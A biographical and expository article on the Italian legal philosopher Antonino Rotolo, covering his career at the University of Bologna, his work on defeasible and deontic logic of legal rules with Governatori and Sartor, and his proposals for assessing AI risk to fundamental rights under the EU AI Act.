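# Antonino Rotolo: legal philosopher, logician and scholar of AI regulation

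## Training and career at the University of Bologna

Antonino Rotolo is an Italian philosopher of law and logician. He holds a chair in the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna and since 2026 has headed Alma AI, the university's interdepartmental institute for human-centred artificial intelligence. Since the 1990s he has studied the logic of legal rules, specifically how to write an exact statement of a rule, its exceptions and the consequences of breaking it, so that a computer could work out what the law requires in a given case. He did much of this work with the logician Guido Governatori and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor. Since 2023 he has also written on AI regulation, starting with a co-authored model for assessing risk. He coordinates EUSAiR, an EU-funded project on supervised testing of AI systems.

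The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, brought the two subjects together. It sets duties for AI according to the risk of its use. It bans a few uses and places the heaviest remaining duties on high-risk systems, which are those in listed sensitive uses such as recruitment or justice. To apply the Act, a company or an authority has to decide whether a system falls under a rule, whether an exception exempts it, and which right takes priority when two conflict. These are old problems in the logic of law that engineers now also have to answer, often before a product is released.

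Rotolo's turn to regulation is recent. ASTP's *Antonino Rotolo*, a profile by a European association for knowledge transfer, dates from his years as the university's vice-rector for research. It lists legal theory, legal logic, deontic logic, formal methods for practical reasoning and theoretical work on AI and law, but not regulation. By June 2026, the University of Bologna's *La bussola della ricerca* (2026), a notice for a seminar on research ethics, described his current work as "at the forefront of AI regulation and ethics".

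### Legal informatics, deontic logic and defeasible reasoning

Legal informatics is the study of how computing can represent, apply and support law, and of the law that governs computing. Italian scholars often call the first part *informatica giuridica* and the second *diritto dell'informatica*. For example, a town council may discount nursery fees according to a family's income and number of children. Turning the council's regulation into a program that calculates each family's fee is a task for *informatica giuridica*, while *diritto dell'informatica* covers whether a family may demand to know how the program calculated the fee.

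Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A lease, for example, may oblige the tenant to pay rent, forbid subletting and permit a cat. Logicians write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*". In the simplest systems, *p* is defined as forbidden when O¬*p* holds (it is obligatory that not-*p*) and as permitted when O¬*p* does not hold. On these definitions nothing can be both permitted and forbidden, so a lease with one clause allowing the cat and another banning it contains a contradiction, which someone has to resolve before a program can use the text. In the ordinary logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is also true, but O*p* does not imply *p*, because a tenant who must pay rent may fail to.

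Defeasible reasoning is reasoning whose conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. For example, a buyer who signs a contract is normally bound by it. If the buyer was sixteen, Italian law lets them escape the contract, but they lose that protection if they forged an identity card to pass for an adult. Each new fact reverses the answer, although none of the earlier facts was false. Classical logic cannot reproduce this directly, because a proved conclusion survives any further premise. Logicians call that property monotonicity and call systems without it nonmonotonic.

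### From philosophy to the logic of analogy

Rotolo took his first degree, in philosophy, at the University of Bologna in 1995, according to the curriculum vitae on the university's *Antonino Rotolo* page. He spent 1998–99 as a visiting doctoral student in the computer science department of King's College London, where he was a member of the Logic and Computation Group, and received his doctorate in philosophy of law from the University of Padua in 2000.

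His early papers have the same mixture. The earliest item in the University of Bologna's list of his publications from 1996 to 2003 is a conference paper with Artosi, Benassi and Governatori on proofs in quantified modal logic, which extends the logic of necessity and possibility to statements about "all" and "some". In 1998 the same four published *Shakespearian Modal Logic*, a study of identity in modal logic. That year Rotolo alone published a chapter on Robert Alexy, the German legal philosopher who treats legal argument as a special case of moral and practical argument in general. In 2000 Artosi, Governatori and Rotolo presented a proof method for "cumulative" systems of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise may overturn a conclusion, but adding an existing conclusion to the premises changes nothing. By then he was also leading a small ministry-funded project on the defeasibility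 of normative reasoning at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia.

Rotolo's doctoral thesis, *Il ragionamento per analogia nel diritto. Problemi logici* (Reasoning by analogy in law: logical problems), examined a form of argument that lawyers use daily but logicians find awkward. Suppose a rule requires bicycles to carry lights after dark, but no rule yet mentions electric scooters. A judge who reasons by analogy extends the duty to scooters because they resemble bicycles in a way that bears on the reason for the rule: drivers have trouble seeing either at night.

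The difficulty in reasoning by analogy is deciding which resemblance matters. Any two things are alike in some respect, and a scooter resembles a bicycle in its handlebars as well as in its poor visibility. Deduction cannot pick out the relevant likeness. Once someone has stated the wider rule that all light vehicles which are hard to see must carry lights, the duty for scooters follows by ordinary logic, but reaching that rule takes analogy. The result is also defeasible. If every scooter on the market already glowed in the dark, the argument for extending the duty to scooters would fail. The question matters in practice in Italy because the provisions that preface the civil code direct judges to the rules on similar cases when no precise provision settles a dispute, but bar them from extending criminal laws in the same way.

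A year later, Rotolo published *Identità e somiglianza* (2001; "Identity and Similarity: An Essay on Analogical Thinking in Law"), a 311-page book from the Bologna publisher Clueb that library cataloguers file under legal interpretation. If *a* is identical to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is identical to *c*, and whatever is true of one is true of the others. If they are only similar, *a* need not resemble *c*, and what is true of one need not be true of the others. For example, a scooter resembles a bicycle, and a bicycle resembles a pram with large wheels, but a court that extended a headlight requirement from each to the next could end up applying it to prams. Rotolo's second monograph, on institutions, powers and obligations, followed in 2002.

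### CIRSFID and the academic posts

After his doctorate, Rotolo first worked as a postdoctoral researcher (2000–02) at CIRSFID, Bologna's research centre for legal history, philosophy and sociology of law, and legal informatics. He then taught philosophy of law in the Law Faculty as a permanent lecturer (2002–07) and associate professor (2007–14), and became full professor of philosophy of law in the Department of Legal Studies in 2014. He also made four research visits to Brisbane, going to Queensland University of Technology in 2000 and 2001, the University of Queensland in 2005, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in 2018.

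Rotolo started at CIRSFID, a centre that helped make it possible for a logician with a philosophy degree to have a career in an Italian law faculty. Palmirani (2014), in *Il CIRSFID e l'informatica giuridica*, traces the centre's beginnings to 1982, when Sartor, then a law student who liked mathematics, asked the legal philosopher Enrico Pattaro for a thesis topic. Pattaro proposed a computer system to manage a bibliography of legal philosophy. The law institute paid a third of the cost in return for a promise to automate its library loans. The work took place in a room under the stairs, beside a terminal for searching the case-law database of Italy's highest court.

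The university made the group an official centre in October 1986, with staff from law, philosophy, engineering, mathematics and statistics. The centre moved into Palazzo Gaudenzi, in via Galliera, in 1987. In 1998 it added legal history to its remit and the corresponding letter to its name. Its work in legal history included digitising some 165,000 manuscript leaves from the Spanish College in Bologna between 1999 and 2013.

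The centre's larger effect was on what Italian law students and legal philosophers study. In 1989 it opened the first Italian doctorate in legal informatics and the law of computing. Pattaro then lobbied the ministry to recognise legal informatics as a branch of the philosophy of law, which it did by decree in October 2000. The decree mattered for Rotolo's career because it placed computational work on law within his discipline, and Italian universities recruit professors by officially defined discipline. A few years later Bologna became the first Italian law faculty to make legal informatics a compulsory course. Palmirani, a member of the centre, wrote this history partly from interviews with Pattaro and Sartor. The dates and decrees are matters of record, but outsiders might rank the Bologna school's importance differently.

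Sartor coordinated the work on logic, the oldest part of the centre's legal informatics. By 2014 the group was working on deontic, defeasible and temporal logic and on formal models of intelligent agents, and Rotolo co-wrote two of the three works that Palmirani cites as examples of its output. He was also associate editor of the centre's journal *Ratio Juris* and assistant editor of its multi-volume *Treatise of Legal Philosophy and General Jurisprudence*, which Pattaro launched in 2000.

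### Vice-rector for research, 2015–21

Rotolo's first administrative office was deputy head of the Department of Legal Studies, with responsibility for research, from 2012 to 2014. In 2015 he became the university's vice-rector for research under the rector Francesco Ubertini. The University of Bologna's *Nomina Prorettore per la ricerca* (2021), the decree that appointed the chemist Alberto Credi to the same post, assigns the vice-rector the duties of promoting and coordinating research in all disciplines, particularly basic research, and looking after research training.

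The first measures came in spring 2016, as part of the university's strategy under the new rector. Rotolo, then vice-rector for research, reviewed them that May in a University of Bologna press release, *La ricerca in Ateneo* (2016). Departments could now hire winners of European Research Council (ERC) grants without a selection procedure. A department that hired a grant winner through an ordinary competition got back the share of its staffing allowance that the post had used. The university also set aside €1 million towards advanced equipment, to encourage groups and departments to share it, and another €1 million for AlmaIdea, a new fund for basic research with no industrial aim. AlmaIdea was also meant to encourage scholars to resubmit ERC proposals that the European evaluators had judged excellent but had not funded.

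Four years later, Bologna had won more than €100 million for 244 projects from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014, compared with €87.8 million over the seven years of the previous programme. In the university's *Research at UniBo*, published in February 2020, Rotolo credited researchers who worked with partners across Europe and the technical staff who helped carry out the projects. It is hard to say how much the 2016 measures or Rotolo's work as vice-rector contributed, because Horizon 2020 was bigger than its predecessor and had started before he took office. Still, 152 of the projects, worth €68.7 million, dated from the preceding three years, well into his term. ERC grants, which the 2016 hiring rules targeted, accounted for 19 projects and €19.5 million.

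Rotolo continued to work in logic during these years. From 2016 to 2019 he was scientific coordinator for Bologna's part of MIREL, a European project on mining legal texts and reasoning with them. In 2018 he joined the steering committee of the DEON Association, which is named after deontic logic.

### Alma AI and the national supercomputing centre

The university set up Alma AI in about 2020 to connect AI researchers across its departments. The computer scientist Michela Milano directed it before Rotolo. In the University of Bologna's June 2021 interview *Artificial intelligence*, Milano described eight scientific units, ranging from the foundations of AI and high-performance computing to medicine, education and the humanities. The unit for law and governance grew out of CIRSFID. Milano said its work included checking whether behaviour complies with the law and finding conflicts between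 regulations on the same subject, both long-standing topics in legal logic. Milano also saw the European regulation on AI, then a proposal, as an opportunity for the institute, whose technical and legal staff could study and test it.

Rotolo was deputy head from 2023 to 2025 and became head in 2026. The University of Bologna's *Organisation*, a chart from his time as deputy, shows Palmirani as director of the law unit. The old centre's name survives in CIRSFID-SG, which the University of Bologna's *Study and Research Centres* lists among the research centres of the Department of Legal Studies. Rotolo's office at Alma AI is at via Galliera 3, the palazzo the legal informaticians moved into in 1987.

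Counts of the institute's size vary with who is included. In 2021, Milano put it at more than 500 people, including doctoral students and research fellows. The University of Bologna's *Presentation* of the institute gives more than 300 researchers in 26 departments, and EUSAiR's *UNIBO* page gives a later figure of over 400 in 27. The annex to the institute's regulations, the University of Bologna's *Allegato 1 al Regolamento del Centro Interdipartimentale Alma Mater Research Institute*, lists 26 departments, including agricultural sciences, classical philology and industrial chemistry. Rotolo now heads the institute, most of whose members work outside law.

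Since 2023 Rotolo has also worked with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher known for work on the ethics of information and AI, at Italy's National Centre for HPC (high-performance computing), Big Data and Quantum Computing. Italy finances the centre through its post-pandemic recovery plan. Together they lead its Ethics and Data Governance Board and its research group on societal implications and impact. Within the group, Rotolo heads projects on methods for studying risk in AI and supercomputing, on AI and demography, and on AI's effects on human knowledge, competence and memory. He is also responsible for data ethics in Bologna's "digital twin", a computer model of the city. In the Italian AI Factory IT4LIA, he is responsible for a task on trust in AI with the National Cybersecurity Agency.

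## The logic of legal rules: work with Guido Governatori and Giovanni Sartor

Guido Governatori is a logician and computer scientist who works in Australia. He was at the University of Queensland in Brisbane when he and Rotolo began writing about legal duties, and later moved to Central Queensland University. Giovanni Sartor, whose student thesis led to the founding of CIRSFID, is a legal theorist who has held posts at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute in Florence.

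Rotolo and Governatori began publishing together in 1996, at first on logic in general. After Rotolo's research visits to Brisbane in 2000 and 2001 they turned to law, and in 2002 they published a logic of violated duties in the proceedings of a London conference. Rotolo's joint papers with Sartor begin in the same year. The University of Bologna's *Publications prior to 2004* lists three from 2002 on legal powers, all written with Jonathan Gelati and two of them also with Governatori.

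### How defeasible logic reaches a conclusion

Most of this work uses defeasible logic, which the American philosopher Donald Nute devised in the 1980s. A theory in this logic contains facts, rules and a priority relation. Facts are statements that nobody disputes. A defeasible rule, written *A* ⇒ *B*, means that *B* normally holds when *A* does. The priority relation determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. Lawyers traditionally give priority to a constitution over a statute, a later statute over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one.

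Many versions also include defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish its opposite. If a signature looks shaky, a court may refuse to conclude that the buyer signed, but the shakiness does not prove that the buyer didn't.

The sixteen-year-old buyer with the forged identity card gives a small theory. The facts are that the buyer signed, was a minor and forged the card. There are three rules:

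- *r1*: signed ⇒ the contract binds the buyer
- *r2*: signed, minor ⇒ the contract does not bind the buyer
- *r3*: signed, minor, forged card ⇒ the contract binds the buyer

Here *r2* outranks *r1*, and *r3* outranks *r2*. To conclude that the contract binds the buyer, a program first looks for a rule with that conclusion whose premises all hold. Then, for every rule with the opposite conclusion, it must either show that a premise fails or find an applicable rule for the original conclusion that outranks it. The only opposing rule is *r2*. Its premises hold, but *r3* outranks it, so the contract binds the buyer.

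Without the forged card, *r3* no longer applies, so no applicable rule outranks *r2*. The conclusion fails, and its opposite passes the test because *r2* outranks *r1*. If the theory contained no priorities, neither conclusion would pass. The number of rules on each side makes no difference. Ten rules for a conclusion cannot overcome one applicable rule against it if none of the ten outranks that rule.

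The logic also establishes when a conclusion fails the test, which becomes important for permissions. To reason about duties, Governatori and Rotolo add deontic rules, whose conclusions are obligations. An evidential rule might establish that a driver was travelling at 100 km/h, and a deontic rule that the driver ought not to have exceeded 50 km/h.

### Duties that arise from a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises from the violation of another obligation. Such obligations are common in law but hard to formalise in deontic logic. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the best-known example. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. All four statements can be true together, yet a standard way of formalising them leads to a contradiction. The first two imply that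 he ought to tell the neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

In their 2002 conference paper *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations*, Governatori and Rotolo introduced a new symbol, ⊗. The expression *A* ⊗ *B* means that *A* is obligatory and that, if *A* fails, *B* becomes obligatory and repairs the failure. A sequence can have any number of items, each becoming obligatory when the one before it fails. A Gentzen system is a set of proof rules that defines a symbol by fixing when a proof may add or remove it. In simplified form, the rule for adding ⊗ combines two norms, one requiring *A* and one requiring *B* when *A* fails, into a single norm requiring *A* ⊗ *B*.

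Suppose clause 4 of a sales contract requires the buyer to pay within 7 days of the invoice, and clause 11 requires a buyer who misses that deadline to pay with 5% interest. A single rule combines the two clauses as "pay within 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% interest". In the journal article *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) define three grades of conduct under such a norm.

| Conduct | Within 7 days? | With 5% interest? | Result |
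|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays on day 5 | Yes | Not needed | Ideal: full compliance |
| Buyer pays on day 20 with interest | No | Yes | Sub-ideal: compliance by compensation |
| Buyer pays on day 20 without interest | No | No | Non-ideal: violation without repair |

Combining the clauses changes the result for a buyer who pays late with interest. If the clauses are read separately, that buyer has obeyed clause 11 but broken clause 4, which on its own offers no means of repair, so the conduct counts as non-ideal. Because the meaning of a clause depends on the clauses around it, Governatori and Rotolo distinguish a normative code, the norms a legislator has issued, from the normative system that results from working out all their combinations. A program that builds the full system can delete redundant norms only at the end, because a norm that looks redundant at the start may still be needed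 to derive another.

The two authors regard a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception. An ordinary exception cancels the general rule, so once we know that a bird is a penguin, we no longer expect it to fly. A violated duty, however, stays in force. The late payer is still in breach of the seven-day deadline, but has a second-best option that the contract accepts. This is also why *A* ⊗ *B* differs from an ordinary "*A* or *B*", where the order doesn't matter. The idea has a precedent in the work of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who described legal obligations as norms that stipulate sanctions.

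In Chisholm's example, the method produces "help ⊗ do not tell". The man who stays at home and keeps quiet is in a sub-ideal situation, the man who stays at home after announcing a visit is in a non-ideal one, and the contradiction disappears. The method's weakness is that its proof rule treats any duty triggered by a breach as reparation for it. Keeping quiet avoids making things worse, but it hardly makes up for failing to help. Similarly, a driver who injures someone and then stops to give their details, as the law requires, has not compensated for the injury. In later work with colleagues, Governatori and Rotolo noted that norms may also specify whether a sanction compensates for the violation.

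Their treatment of conflict raises a similar difficulty, because they count two opposite duties as conflicting only if neither has a fallback, meaning a second duty that applies when the first is broken. If one by-law requires a fence and another forbids it, the two conflict. If the second by-law also charges a fee to anyone who builds a fence anyway, the by-laws no longer conflict, since a householder can build the fence and pay the fee. But a householder who has to pay for obeying the first by-law might still see a conflict.

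In *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (2020), the logician Timo Lang later proved that a substantial part of the system, as Governatori, Rotolo and others had developed it, translates into classical modal logic. Within that part, ⊗ looks more like a convenient way to write norms than a means of expressing something older logics could not, though convenience matters a good deal when writing hundreds of clauses for a computer.

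### Checking business processes against the law

The ordered sequence has a practical use in software that checks whether a company's procedures comply with the law. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) reports on the development and evaluation of one such checker, Regorous. Regorous follows compliance by design, an approach Governatori had proposed with Shazia Sadiq, in which a company checks a procedure while planning it instead of auditing the results afterwards. Regorous was not Rotolo's project, but the rule language behind this approach combines defeasible logic with the logic of violations that he and Governatori had developed together.

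The check needs two inputs. One is a model of the business process, essentially a flowchart, annotated with each task's data, resources and effects. The other is the regulation, written as rules. The software can then follow each path through the flowchart, work out which duties are in force after each task and determine whether later tasks fulfil them.

Suppose the buyer in the contract above is a company whose accounts department approves small invoices in three days and sends large ones to a director, who takes twelve. Small invoices are paid on time, so that path complies fully. The path for large invoices always misses the deadline. If its payment task adds the 5% interest, the path complies by compensation, and the company can decide whether to accept paying interest on every large purchase. If the task omits the interest, the process as designed violates the contract, and the company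 can learn this before any invoice arrives. A yes-or-no check would not distinguish between the last two cases.

In 2023 Rotolo, Governatori and Claudio Novelli proposed the same kind of check for the AI Act. Rotolo has since used ordered sequences to rank rights as well as duties.

### Creating legal effects by declaration

The work with Sartor began with the many legal rules that give people the power to change what they or others must do, rather than telling them what to do. For example, an employer can end an employment contract by giving notice, and a creditor can free a debtor by cancelling the debt.

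*Normative autonomy and normative co-ordination* (Gelati, Rotolo and colleagues, 2004), the journal version of the 2002 work, defines declarative power as the ability to create duties, permissions or further powers, for oneself or others, by proclaiming them. The proclamation takes effect only if a rule grants that power. For example, "you are dismissed" counts as a dismissal when a manager with authority over hiring says it to an employee, but not when a colleague does. Philosophers call this relation "counting as", and it also covers physical acts, as when tearing up a receipt counts as releasing the debtor. To formalise it, the group used a conditional at least as strong as the cumulative logic that Rotolo had studied with Artosi and Governatori, along with an operator that marks a result as valid within a particular institution.

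Gelati and colleagues used the same tools to separate two relationships that often occur together. Representation is the power to act in someone else's name, while mandate is the duty to do what someone has asked. A person with a power of attorney to sell a house can bind the owner without having promised to sell. A dealer who agrees to buy a painting for a client has a duty to buy it, but may have to do so in the dealer's own name.

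The earliest version of the analysis appeared in a 2002 volume on the law of electronic agents, programs that trade or negotiate on someone's behalf. The group tested it on the contract-net protocol, a procedure in which one program announces a task, others bid for it and the announcing program awards the contract. Each step creates commitments by declaration, so programs with no fixed duties towards one another can organise their work as they go.

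### Explaining a legal decision

Rotolo and Sartor also shared an interest in legal argument. They edited the *Handbook of Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2018) with Giorgio Bongiovanni, Gerald Postema, Chiara Valentini and Douglas Walton. Sartor wrote its chapter on defeasibility in law.

In *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, Rotolo and Sartor (2023) distinguish causal from rational explanations of legal decisions. A causal explanation cites influences such as the judges' politics or religious convictions, while a rational explanation reconstructs the legal reasons that make the decision seem right to its supporters. Their example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. An opponent of the ruling can set out the majority's reasoning accurately without accepting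 it. On this account, a justification and a rational explanation can consist of the same arguments, but they differ in whether the speaker endorses the decision or only reports why others do.

Rotolo and Sartor make this precise with a small theory adapted from temporary Italian measures against COVID-19. Its facts are that someone has tested positive, is vaccinated, is old and is not wearing a mask. A positive test normally means the virus will spread, but stronger rules block that conclusion if the person wears a mask or is in quarantine. Spread among the vaccinated suggests low lethality, but spread among the old suggests high lethality, and the rule about age prevails. High lethality causes hospitals to collapse, which makes a lockdown obligatory.

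A sufficient explanation of the lockdown is a smallest set of arguments that supports the conclusion and defends it against any argument that could defeat it. Here it depends on the positive test and the person's age, but not on vaccination. A necessary explanation identifies something without which the conclusion would fail, such as either of those two facts. A contrastive explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result. If the person had worn a mask, the rule about masks would have defeated the conclusion that the virus spreads, and with it the lockdown. Someone who objects to the lockdown may most want to know about the mask, even though it is not among the reasons for the lockdown.

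When a system reaches its answer by applying rules, these explanations can draw on the inferences that produced it. Rotolo and Sartor point out that with an opaque machine-learning system, someone has to construct a separate legal argument to match the system's output. That argument may be legally sound without accurately reflecting how the system works.

Cecilia Di Florio, Rotolo, Governatori and Sartor wrote a 2023 paper on stable explanations, according to the University of Bologna's *Publications* page. An explanation is stable if it supports the same legal conclusion whatever other facts come to light.

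### Permission and proof in the papers of 2025

Rotolo's recent work with Governatori concentrates on permission. An action is strongly permitted when a norm expressly allows it, usually as an exception to a ban, and weakly permitted when no applicable norm forbids it. *Judicial Permission* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) studies weak permissions that result from criminal trials, where a court finds that a prohibition does not apply.

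They model the trial as a game in which prosecution and defence take turns to present arguments. Each side has rules that the other does not know about, and whatever one side reveals becomes available to both. Their formal example shows how a prosecutor can lose by presenting too much. In a concrete version, a museum employee is accused of stealing a painting, and the prosecutor would win by relying on fingerprints alone. If the prosecutor adds phone records showing that the employee was in the building that night, the defence can argue that she must have been on shift, and that camera footage of her workstation rules her out. In a second example the prosecutor wins only by presenting everything, so neither strategy is always best.

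A prosecutor can fail because the evidence does not show that the accused committed the act, or because the law does not forbid the act. Only the second kind of failure bears on whether others may do the same. The model separates evidential claims from deontic claims and allows each its own standard of proof.

Governatori had earlier matched these standards to different strengths of proof in defeasible logic. For a "scintilla of evidence", any chain of rules leading to the claim is enough, regardless of opposing evidence. The difference between "preponderance of evidence" and "beyond reasonable doubt" depends on how the logic treats unresolved conflicts. Suppose footage suggests that the accused broke into a shop, one witness places her in another city, and an equally credible witness denies it. Under the preponderance standard, the alibi is unproved and drops out, so the footage establishes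 guilt. Under the stricter standard, the unproved alibi still has enough support to block that conclusion. The model uses no probabilities, which makes the reasoning easy to inspect but leaves no direct way to express that one witness is slightly more believable than another.

The stricter standard corresponds to grounded semantics, which starts from arguments that nothing attacks and adds only those that the accepted arguments defend against every attack. This causes a problem for permission. Suppose one rule requires a nurse to disclose a patient's condition, another forbids it, and neither outranks the other. Intuitively, neither duty prevails, so the nurse is weakly permitted to disclose and weakly permitted to stay silent. Under grounded semantics, however, the two arguments remain undecided. Since neither duty has definitely failed, neither permission follows. *Weak Permission is not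 Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori 2024) proves that three of the standard approaches have this problem when obligations conflict. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo 2025) proposes a new semantics that supports weak permission in such cases.

### Translating the law into rules

All these methods start from rules that somebody has already written in logical form. Lawyers can object that most of the difficulty lies in this translation, because the translator must first settle what the text means. For the town council that discounts nursery fees according to family income, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the pension of a grandmother living with the family counts. The program will calculate every fee on that basis, even if a court would have read the regulation differently.

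The ordered sequence involves the same kind of choices. Writing the late-payment clause as "pay within 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% interest" implies that paying interest fully makes up for paying late. A seller who believes that late payment also entitles them to cancel the contract would reject the translation.

Rotolo and Sartor state that they assume a ready-made base of rules and concepts, so their article offers no way to reduce the manual work. They do partly address the problem of disputed meanings, building on earlier work by Rotolo, Walton and others. The translator can include rules about interpretation instead of choosing one reading in advance. Each of these rules applies a recognised method of reading statutes, such as ordinary meaning, coherence with other provisions, or purpose, to reach a particular reading of the text. Rules supporting rival readings then compete in the same way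 as any other rules.

In the nursery example, a rule based on ordinary meaning might count everyone in the home as family, and so include the pension. A rule based on purpose might tie the discount to what the parents can afford, and so exclude it. If purpose has priority, the program leaves the pension out, and a critic can see both the rejected reading and the priority that defeated it. If nobody has set a priority, neither reading succeeds and the program cannot calculate the fee, which is inconvenient but shows the council that someone has to choose between the readings.

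This helps only with disputes that the translator has noticed, and each additional reading means more rules to write by hand. Lawyers also often disagree about the priorities themselves, which the logic can apply but not provide. The method therefore suits a payment clause with a fixed deadline better than a duty to act "reasonably", where most of the legal work is deciding what the word requires.

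## Assessing AI risks to fundamental rights under the AI Act

The University of Bologna's list of Rotolo's publications includes two papers on the AI Act from 2023, when the Act was still a draft. He wrote one with Floridi, the legal scholars Claudio Novelli and Federico Casolari, and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. It is a five-page article in *AI & Society* that proposes a new way to estimate how risky an AI system is. He wrote the other, on automating compliance, with Novelli and Governatori.

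*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) is a longer version of the risk article, published a year later by the same five authors. It criticises how the Act sorts AI systems. The draft Act had four categories of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), and a system's category depended mainly on its field of use. For example, one university might use a program to mark entrance exams, with no appeal, while another uses the same program to mark weekly exercises that a lecturer then rereads. Both uses fall under education and carry the same duties, although a wrong mark does far more harm in the entrance exam.

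The objection is also about rights. Lawyers normally use a proportionality test to decide whether a benefit justifies harm to privacy or equality. The test requires a limit on a right to be suitable, necessary and not excessive relative to its benefit, and the result depends on the circumstances. Novelli and colleagues argue that by fixing a system's risk category in advance, the Act also fixes the outcome of that test. It treats rights like technical standards, which a product either meets or fails, so its rules may be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

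The final Act partly addresses this complaint. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed field if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

### A model from climate research

The alternative comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The panel explains risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Climate researchers later added a fourth factor, response. Novelli and colleagues apply all four to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

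| Factor | In a flood | In software that predicts reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the source of harm | Heavy rain | An opaque model, outdated or biased data |
| Exposure: what it could harm | Houses beside a river | Defendants, equality, the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability: what makes harm more serious | Cellars, poor drainage | Poverty, ethnicity, judges who cannot interpret the predictions |
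| Response: existing protection | Flood barriers | Data standards, human oversight, rules against using postcodes |

The factors affect one another. Biased data does more damage in an opaque model, because nobody can see the error and correct it. The damage is greater still where defendants already face discrimination. The assessment also covers wider effects, such as lawsuits over wrongly prolonged detention and the benefits society would lose by banning the software.

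Hazard and response determine how likely harm is, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it would be. A grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood gives the risk category. Major harm, for example, counts as an unacceptable risk if its likelihood is above 40%, a high risk between 20% and 40%, and a limited risk below 20%. The same software could therefore fall into different categories in two courts if one trains its judges to interpret the predictions and excludes postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, while the other does neither.

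### Testing whether the category is proportionate

The grid gives only a provisional category. The next step is to check whether the restrictions that come with it are proportionate, using a formula from Robert Alexy, the legal philosopher on whom Rotolo had published a chapter in 1998. In simplified form, it is:

weight = (*I* × *A*) / (*C* × *B*)

Here *I* is how far the restrictions interfere with the value the software serves, and *A* is the general importance of that value. *C* is how important it is, in this scenario, to protect the value the software endangers, and *B* is that value's general importance. *I* is 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk duties, 2 for limited-risk duties and 1 for minimal-risk treatment.

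Novelli and colleagues suggest that the result should lie between 1 and 4, since restrictions are too weak below 1 and too strict above 4. The upper limit reflects a principle in British safety law that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The burden of a restriction may therefore be somewhat greater than the protection it provides.

In the reoffending example, the software serves public safety but threatens the principle of criminal culpability, which is that courts punish people only for what they are personally to blame for. If *A*, *B* and *C* are all 4, a ban scores (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4 and is only just proportionate. If protecting culpability mattered less, with *C* at 2, the ban would score 8 and the software would belong in a less restrictive category.

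With the original figures, however, high-risk duties would also fall within the range, scoring (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1. The test therefore excludes lighter regulation but doesn't determine whether to ban the software or regulate it heavily. The final Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and classes other police tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk.

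Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign binding numbers to rights, and that attempts to rank the EU's fundamental rights have failed. They use numbers for clarity and think comparisons without numbers would also work.

### Who would use the model

Novelli and colleagues propose three uses for their model. Regulators could use it to apply the Act's categories scenario by scenario. Companies could use it to show that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, or for the internal risk management that Article 9 requires. The authors consider the regulators' use the least practicable, because the Act follows the pattern of product safety law. They also assign the Article 9 duty to deployers, the organisations that use a system, but it falls on providers, which develop systems or put them on the market, as Schuett (2022) explained in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence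 Act*, an analysis of the draft.

The authors anticipate several objections, including that a detailed assessment may give companies less guidance than a simple list of uses. They reply that the European Commission could publish the main risk factors for each field and the general weight of each principle, and leave national authorities to assess particular cases. Countries might then enforce the Act differently, but the authors consider attention to context necessary and rely on the Commission and the EU Court of Justice to supervise.

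They also concede that the extra work could deter investment at first. They suggest automating part of it and starting with a few companies whose systems pose less risk. In the long run, they expect companies to save money because fewer systems would be subject to unnecessary duties, but they give no cost figures.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

In 2023 the European Parliament added a fundamental rights impact assessment to the draft AI Act. Users of high-risk AI would have to work out how a system might affect people's rights before putting it into service. In *Automating Business Process Compliance for the EU AI Act*, Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo propose handling this assessment with the kind of software that checks business processes against the law.

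The software would look for breaches of legal duties and weigh the values at stake, using ⊗ to rank them. Many AI systems have no flowchart to check, but the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and software can use these to reconstruct an approximate flowchart. The authors advise against using machine learning for the assessment, because the tool might then be a high-risk system that also needs an assessment. The six-page paper outlines the method but doesn't present a working program.

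Rotolo returned to the subject in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), a chapter written with Beatrice Ferrigno, Jose Miguel Angel Garcia Godinez, Novelli and Sartor. The chapter describes the assessment in Article 27 of the final Act, but mixes in duties from the 2023 draft.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants usually does not have to carry out the assessment, although its software is high-risk. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human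 oversight, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The organisation must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

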